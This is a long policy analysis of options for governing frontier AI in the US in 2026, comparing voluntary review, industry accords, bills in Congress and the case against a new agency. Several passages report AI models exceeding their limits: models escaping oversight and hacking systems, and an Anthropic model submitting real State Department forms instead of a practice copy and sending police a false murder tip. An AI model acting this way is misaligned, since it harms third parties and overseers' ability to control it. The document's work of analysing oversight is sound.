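On September 29 Trump signed another order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which mostly concerned terminology. It required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition, and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send Congress a new definition, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

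The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, dealt more with safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are not on the list. The two-page accord describes four layers of protection but gives no dates for them.

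Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. On December 3, 2026, it met the companies, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, and agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines.

| Layer in the accord | What each company has agreed to do | By |
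|---|---|---|
| Controls on models during training and use | Announce a plan and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

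A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards due in January are each company's own, so two companies could both comply while holding their models to very different levels of safety.

The accord allows only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, according to Mascellino. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

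### What the law requires and what officials expect

By the summer of 2026, early government access had become normal for the leading US developers. Forlini reports that after the Anthropic and OpenAI episodes in June, Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden told clients to consider leaving room for a 30-day review in their launch plans. This is not a licensing system in law, but the Center for American Progress understandably called it a de facto one.

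| Practice | Legal status in early December 2026 | Legal risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a model for federal review before release | Voluntary under the June order | None under the order |
| Hiring an external auditor | Voluntary under the September accord | None under the accord |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | Compulsory for large frontier developers under California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
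| Obeying export controls placed on a model | Compulsory under federal export law | Civil or criminal penalties |

A voluntary review can still be hard to refuse because the June order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. A company that declines a review breaks no federal rule, but the Commerce Department can still apply export controls to its model, as it did to Anthropic's.

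Critics of the order worry about the opposite problem. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Both complaints can be fair, because an informal system can put heavy pressure on a company that officials are watching while doing nothing about one they have overlooked.

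### Who does the testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, seems the natural choice to run these reviews. In June 2025 the department gave the US AI Safety Institute this new name and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI can publish its findings and recommend fixes, but it cannot require developers to submit a model, delay a release or fine anyone. The bills before Congress would change that.

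In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart test versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. In 2025, CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That September, CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much easier to hijack than leading US models. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models, but it can test a US company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

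The June order gave CAISI no role of its own. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they need only consult the Commerce Department through the institute that houses CAISI. Hassabis expects the public side of the oversight body he proposes to build expertise over time, but the order gave the main decisions to intelligence and security officials, who can share less of what they learn.

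Companies have meanwhile given outside reviewers access voluntarily, on terms they set themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

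Unlike a 30-day review, these arrangements let assessors inside a company study models that it may never release. METR used its access to Anthropic to report in November that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can decide what its assessors may tell the public or end the review when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a bank has neither power over its government examiner.

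### Five problems for an industry-funded body

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, support a body like the one Hassabis proposes but identify five problems in his design. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Nguyen and colleagues' first worry is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and too many bad securities received good ratings. FINRA's public majority on the board does not fully solve this, because public members can have conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would not let money from AI companies influence the definition of "safe" or "tested". Industry would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the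 public would run the evaluations. The September accord is more exposed to this problem than Hassabis's plan, because under the accord each company chooses and hires its own auditor.

A review body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. But if intelligence agencies controlled it, the public would learn very little. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding who will see what before the first secret finding. The public would see ratings, companies would receive confidential reports, and cleared officials would receive classified details. The Trump administration's unpublished framework includes no comparable disclosure to the public.

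They also doubt that other countries would accept international standards from an American body funded by American companies. Many citizens would not trust the body either if it tested for cyberattacks but ignored jobs and privacy. Reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups might help, as might protected funding for research on people's rights. Starting with voluntary review has little effect on this problem.

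Access matters more for deciding which step should come first. Evaluators currently see only what a company chooses to show them, usually for one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies promise money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Such a contract could make the voluntary stage much more dependable without waiting for Congress, though it would bind only the companies that signed.

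The last problem is measurement, on which Hassabis's plan depends. He would make the tests compulsory after they prove effective, but Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, results often come without a statement of their uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the model. The voluntary stage could last indefinitely if the government waits for robust tests, but acting sooner may give legal force to a test that misses the danger.

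Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. This is a sensible way to begin, but Hassabis ultimately wants the body to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and approving a company's processes does not show that.

### When companies withdraw their promises

A voluntary stage can also fail because a company changes its mind. Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than a thousand people later signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited this decision among their reasons. Nobody could fine the company for the change, and California's SB 53 would not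 have prevented it, since developers can still weaken their published frameworks.

Other companies have also dropped voluntary commitments or said they might relax them. In February 2025 Google removed a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. That April, OpenAI said it might relax some of its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The 2023 commitments had mixed results even where companies did not formally withdraw them. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had published far more evidence of keeping its promises than Apple, which had joined later.

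A company loses little by keeping a promise to share a finished model with testers for a few weeks, and the leading developers have generally done so. A promise to stop work while competitors continue is harder to keep, because the company could lose its position in the industry. The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that voluntary review is most likely to fail when a test finds something serious enough to justify a long delay, and by then the public would be relying on that review.

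Governments also abandon oversight, as happened with the reporting duty that Biden imposed. Making review compulsory would therefore protect it only if Congress put the requirement in a statute.

### The reply on speed and expertise

Defenders of the voluntary route can accept most of this and still think voluntary review is the best way to start, mainly because it is faster. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Anthropic and the government resolved the dispute over its models in less than three weeks in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from a restricted launch to a broad release in about two weeks. Hassabis wants tests that change every few months because he expects the dangers to change as quickly. A legislature could not rewrite a detailed statute at that pace,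 although it could let an agency set the tests.

Their other argument is that most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Hassabis wants substantial industry funding so that the body he proposes can afford the experts and the computing power. Nguyen and colleagues agree that industry could pay for and staff most of what is missing, but they think someone else has to bring the parties together and lead the design.

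The argument about expertise is strong, and CAISI's work with OpenAI supports it. The record on speed is harder to interpret, because the quickest cooperation came while the government was showing that it could take a model off the market. This is some evidence that voluntary review works well when backed by a legal threat. It is much weaker evidence about how Hassabis's first stage would work, because the standards body would have no power over a company that declined to take part.

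## The case for binding standards from the start

Other people think the first AI law should let a regulator set safety standards and take dangerous models off the market. They see no reason to wait for a study or a voluntary trial to finish.

### The coalition's letter to the Senate

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), sent the Senate's leaders a letter signed by nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies"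 to set enforceable safety standards, and called this a minimum requirement.

The signatories' reasons came mostly from that summer, when AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and several whistleblowers came forward. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, so neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They wanted independent evaluations both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law.

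Some of this evidence supports tougher disclosure laws, including ones that cover near misses, as much as it supports binding standards. The best reason to have standards as well is that disclosure alone cannot stop a company from continuing to use a weak safeguard.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and on foreign interference online, and had failed both times. He therefore wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

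Another argument, which doesn't depend on how dangerous anyone thinks AI is, starts from what the government already does. Five Democratic senators complained in August that federal oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If officials are going to hold back models anyway, then with written standards companies would at least know what they have to do, and courts would have something to check.

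### A floor that can only rise

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, shows how such standards might work. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, as they do under California's SB 53, but a federal regulator would decide what counts as adequate. The rules would cover only developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

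Each framework would have to address five dangers: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; loss of control; and the automation of AI research. For each, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, what test results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. Every three months, the developer would also report confidentially on how far it had automated its own research with AI.

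The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, and no revision could leave the public less protected. ARI wants this limit because companies can currently weaken their commitments whenever they like, as Anthropic did in February. When one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private assessors might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether the frameworks are adequate, since that judgement shapes the next round of rules.

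ARI also proposes an emergency power for dangers the standards don't cover. A senior official could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already on the market. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed time limit ran out. To win an extension, the government would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

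Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published similar principles in October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to write measurable standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe. The standards would cover agents that escape secure testing environments, with closer review of systems able to improve themselves. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model meets the standards before its developer could release it. Cantwell's plan is closer to licensing than ARI's, which relies mainly on scheduled examinations.

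### Licences for training, computing and applications

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, would go much further. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, calls for an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, with commissioners from both parties and funding from fees on the companies it regulates. The agency would issue three kinds of licence.

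| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10^25 operations | A plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building products on a licensed model | Declaring the product's purpose and sector |

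These limits reach well beyond the leading companies. A data centre exactly at the compute limit would need about three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so many facilities too small for frontier training would still need a licence. Developers could at least get automatic approval for an application very similar to one already licensed.

ControlAI would also ban building models of any size that surpass humans at general tasks, escape their assigned environment, or improve other AI systems. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The ban on AI improving AI would be especially disruptive. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, so the ban, taken literally, would outlaw much of what frontier developers now do.

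ControlAI thinks the government must control the development of dangerous AI, because it may be too late to act once a superintelligent system exists. People who accept that premise have good reason to support requiring licenses for training AI systems, not just for releasing them. Those who think superintelligence is distant or controllable will see this as a very large licensing system built around one unproven danger.

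### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills before Congress. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

Under the bill outlined in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), government evaluators inside each company would test models against government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy liked that it left Utah room to set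 its own safeguards.

The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an escaped model hacked a company's systems, as happened in July, the company could seek damages under this rule without waiting for a regulator to act.

Its biggest departure from earlier bills is that it deals with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing the models. Hashim and colleagues say that this power, together with the power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that in turn build their own, perhaps faster than people can follow.

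This has some support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Some who asked for the means to slow down may still not want CAISI to set limits on its own. Whitesides's bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track the trend.

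Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's licensing system would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private assessors licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations, would judge the models in place of government testers. Like the SAFE draft, the bill leaves stronger state laws in force.

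The two bills would have different effects if the regulator had too few staff. Under licensing, developers would have to wait for the agency. With a power to block, a model that appears to meet the standards can go ahead unless the Secretary intervenes, so an overworked agency may miss a dangerous one. Schiff's reliance on private assessors would reduce the delay, but it again raises the question of who pays them and whether they stay independent.

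### How these plans are staged

A law can grant binding powers from the start and phase in some of its rules later. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Regulators need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards.

This sequence is unusual because the strongest power comes first. Until government evaluators work inside the companies, the Secretary would have to decide when to use that power based mostly on voluntary reviews, reports under state laws, whistleblowers and the news, so an early halting order might rest on limited evidence. But without that power, the government would have to improvise during those 18 months with laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

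ARI stages the testing instead. At first the government would conduct every examination. Once an official certified that there were enough good private assessors, each developer would face two examinations for each danger, one by the government and one by an accredited assessor the developer chose. Eventually two private assessors would do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would always conduct some examinations itself to maintain its skill. If a trustworthy market of private assessors never developed, the government would continue to conduct every examination.

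Cantwell's plan also has to proceed in stages, because NIST must finish its standards before an auditor can confirm that a model meets them. A law like this would therefore have to specify what happens to models that are ready before the standards are.

The SAFE draft differs from the study-first bills mainly in that its later stages would take effect without another vote in Congress. Opponents would have to pass a law to stop them. After Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme, by contrast, Congress would have to pass another law before any standard applied.

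### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The leading developers also want federal law to require evaluations, but their proposals make it much harder for the government to act on a bad result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes line by line through the blueprint OpenAI published on June 2, 2026.

OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate each frontier model before release and that large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Under its proposal, Congress would adopt the main ideas of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. OpenAI says it wants a law because democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. It also wants one national framework that gives companies certainty and does not burden startups unnecessarily.

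However, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the evaluation would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. She also worries that Congress could displace state laws immediately, while the federal standards and testing methods meant to replace them might take years, leaving neither in place. If a developer releases a dangerous model, the blueprint relies on liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that it covers this in a single sentence of principle.

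Anthropic's June framework compared AI testing to aviation safety and would have let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed testing, according to Khan. The draft bill it later circulated in Congress was much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

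SB 53 uses similar figures mainly to determine what a company must assess and report. Anthropic would use these figures to limit when the government can stop a model, and a near miss like July's might not qualify as grounds for stopping one.

Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that evaluators could certify themselves, and expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Commerce could never set standards for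 evaluators or models, so only Congress could strengthen the regime.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June framework and called its contents "sensible policies". Hashim suspects that Anthropic, recently targeted by a capricious administration, was protecting itself. He praises the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Some critics thought the bill covered too much. The investor David Sacks warned that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

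Anthropic has a fair reason to want a judge involved, since in June the government took its models off the market without one. ARI's plan also includes a judge, but it would halt the model before the court decides, whereas Anthropic would make the government win its case first. If a model could do serious damage within days, that timing could matter more than the wording of the legal test.

| Proposal | Who would test | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
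|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary blocks it or issues an emergency order | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private assessors | By refusing approval | Remain |
| ARI's blueprint | Government first, private assessors later | Immediate order, then a court decides | Remain |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | CAISI's evaluation cannot block release | Displaced on frontier safety |
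| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce must first persuade a court | Displaced on frontier safety |

### Writing standards before the science is settled

Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. This is a bigger problem for binding standards than for voluntary review, because under binding standards a bad test could also keep a safe model off the market.

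Khan finds no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, or even to test whether AI can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. She argues that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until people can measure it. Definitions are also a problem. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

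ARI would begin with what developers can already do. It chose its five dangers with companies' current testing in mind, and the first standards would draw on commitments that companies have already published. The regulator could require a company to name an officer responsible for safety, test a model before using it internally, or stop when the model crosses the company's own threshold, all without an exact measure of danger. If people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would have further development or deployment stop until the disagreement is settled, so the developer would bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

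This is a good answer for rules about how companies behave, but it is less convincing for the ratchet. If an early standard turned out to be misguided, the regulator could relax it only by showing that the public would be no less safe, and the measurements needed to show that don't yet exist. ARI would let the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is a long time to keep a misguided AI standard in place.

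The SAFE draft's limits on pace partly avoid the measurement problem. Growth in capabilities is hard to measure reliably, but CAISI could instead limit inputs such as the computing power used in training, which is much easier to measure. Such a limit would be crude, because better methods let developers get more from the same computing power. It could still start sooner than one that depended on a new science of evaluation.

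### Whether approval would end open-weight models

Critics of release approval fear that no regulator would dare to approve an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and users can train the model to ignore its safeguards. Officials who expect to be blamed for any disaster would have a strong reason to refuse approval.

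The objection is strongest against ControlAI's plan. Developers building on a licensed model would need their own licences, but people can adapt an open model without contacting the company that made it. The SAFE draft might discourage open release through liability instead. A developer liable for its model's unintended actions would take on a risk with every copy, unless the law limited its liability for other people's changes.

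Supporters of standards can reply that most open models would fall outside the rules. ARI says only the largest training runs reach 10^26 operations, and a university or startup spending less than $100 million a year on training would have no duties. Cantwell would write separate standards for open-source models, which she thinks would give their developers clearer guidance and help the United States lead in the field. A threshold of 10^25, as in ControlAI's plan and Anthropic's draft, would cover more open models.

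Size limits would probably exempt most open-weight models from approval, but not the most capable ones. Downloaded models are hard to recall, which is also a reason to require approval before release, because the government has little chance to act afterward. The requirement could stop companies from openly releasing these models, at least until someone finds safeguards that users cannot remove. Many supporters of licensing would accept that loss. The safety gain would be smaller than it looks, though, if people could still download an equally capable model from a developer abroad, as they already can with DeepSeek's models.

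## The case against a new AI agency

Some people think Congress should not create an AI regulator at any stage, even one whose first duties are modest. They give four main reasons. Existing regulators and courts can already deal with harmful uses of AI. An agency set up to study AI will look for rules to write. Large companies will influence the agency to serve their own interests. Finally, the agency will be hard to close if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

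### The White House's March 2026 framework

The Trump administration made this its stated position in March 2026, when the White House told Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that Congress instead rely on existing regulators that know their own industries and on industry-led standards, and that it override state laws on AI development. The White House had set out a strategy in earlier documents, but in this one it asked Congress for particular laws, as CSET points out in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

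The framework allowed some oversight. It said national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and should plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June fits this fairly well, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release.

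Later steps are harder to reconcile with the framework. In July the administration considered a FINRA-style body that would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Officials could therefore have argued that they were extending an existing regulator. They circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

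On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. The Force's leaders called this "not optional" but did not explain how they would enforce it (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Within days, the Force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

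The administration has created no new rulemaking body, so it has technically kept to its framework. But it no longer leaves frontier models to sector regulators and industry standards. Companies may be worse off than they would be under a regulator, because the October statement did not define "incident" and they had no chance to comment on a draft.

Republican resistance in Congress is partly about how much power an agency would have. On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and see new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he objected that the board and the department would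 have too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Cruz was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether anyone trusted companies approaching record stock market listings to put safety ahead of profit.

### Existing regulators and courts already reach harmful uses

Many AI risks arise in fields that government already regulates. Fraud laws still apply when someone uses AI to commit fraud, and medical device rules still apply when a device contains AI. *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, calls technologies in already regulated fields "born captive" and others "born free". The institute adds that rules suited to self-driving cars would make no sense for military drones, which is a good reason to doubt that one agency could write rules for every use of AI.

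The argument is much weaker for what happens inside frontier companies. Anthropic's October disclosure concerned a model it had asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. No sector regulator supervises a company's internal tests, though a court could award damages to someone they harmed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute itself allows that existential risks may need special and more aggressive measures.

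Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposes a central AI regulator, also thinks policing harmful uses is not enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines criminals using one model to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to investigate each fraud, while the developer could have little or no duty to prevent them, even though it might have been able to stop most of them.

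### An agency founded to study will look for rules to write

An agency's leaders usually want a bigger budget and more influence. If they report that a technology needs no regulation, they give Congress a reason to cut both. This reasoning comes from public choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own interests. On this view, starting with study is risky because it creates a group of experts whose careers depend on regulation following.

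CAISI is the nearest American test, and so far it has become less important. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials there. CAISI is only one case, and it answers to a president who prefers light regulation, but it shows that a body set up to study AI can weaken as well as grow.

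Other people do want to enlarge CAISI. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the Great American AI Act, the House draft published in June, would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for it, and the SAFE draft would let it set standards. A more convincing version of the argument is that a study body gives Congress a convenient place to put new powers, whatever the body's staff want.

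Existing agencies can also expand their reach. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting China's access to advanced chips, under a policy meant to cover few products but guard them closely. Buyers found ways around the rules. By January 2025, Ball notes, the department was trying to regulate the spread of large computing clusters and advanced models worldwide. The bureau responsible was decades old and short of money throughout this period.

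### Large companies will shape it and use it against rivals

A frontier AI agency would be particularly vulnerable to regulatory capture, because it would depend on the companies it regulates for much of its information and many of its recruits. It might write rules that suit the largest companies, such as an audit requirement that would cost OpenAI very little but could ruin a startup. This could happen without corruption, because officials who deal with the same few companies every week will tend to defer to them on technical questions.

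Ball accepts the general theory but thinks that in recent decades big technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about professions and industries that AI threatens, such as law, medicine, education and the media. They could press a central regulator to slow AI down, or to require a licensed professional to check its work. Ball wants legislatures to settle such conflicts in the open. His worry applies mainly to an agency with a broad remit, because one that could act only on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could do little to protect lawyers' fees.

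Companies can also influence policy when there is no agency to capture. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his June order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An agency that has to publish drafts and answer comments at least leaves a record of which changes each party requested.

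A company that captures a regulator can use it to burden rivals, whereas talking the president out of a rule does not burden them. Size thresholds like those in California's law reduce this danger by exempting small companies. The thresholds need regular updating because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary and within reach of much smaller developers.

### An agency is hard to close

A new AI agency may survive even if AI proves easier to control than people feared, because its staff will have jobs to defend and the companies it regulates will have already paid to comply. Opponents conclude that Congress should wait, since it can create an agency later, but that reasoning holds only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

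American history suggests that closing a regulator is slow but possible. The Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 to regulate railways, lasted until 1995. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares and routes, closed at the end of 1984, six years after Congress voted to deregulate airlines. An expiry date, like the seven-year limit in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would make closure much easier, but a deadlocked Congress could let a useful agency lapse.

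### Whether the case reaches a body that only studies

Much of this criticism would not apply to a body that could test models and publish its findings but not make rules. The reach of existing law is hardly an argument against such a body, because a ban on fraud doesn't reveal what an unreleased model can do. The March framework itself called for security agencies to find out what such models can do.

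The worry about self-expansion applies fully, because it concerns exactly this kind of body. The worry about capture applies only in part, because the body would have no rules for companies to turn against their rivals. Companies could still influence its findings by choosing what to show it, and its reports could damage a competitor, as CAISI's critical tests of DeepSeek's models might have done. Permanence matters least, because an unneeded study body costs taxpayers little and developers almost nothing.

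### Sector regulators with more expertise

Most opponents of a new agency still want the government to act, and the simplest option is to give existing regulators more AI specialists. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. With the right staff, it could test driving software too, and it already understands car safety well. The White House would also add regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI products under relaxed rules.

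Regulating uses of AI can be more burdensome than it sounds, because the rules fall on every business that uses AI, while rules for frontier developers would bind only a few companies. Ball complains that laws like Colorado's 2024 AI law add paperwork without defining responsible use. He would prefer regulators to set measurable standards for the industries they oversee.

The bigger problem is that sector regulators typically don't encounter a model until somebody has built it into a car or a medical device, and by then the developer may have released it to millions of people. Hiring experts would not change that. Congress would have to give some agency a right to examine models before release, which is much of what opponents of a new regulator want to avoid.

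### Liability

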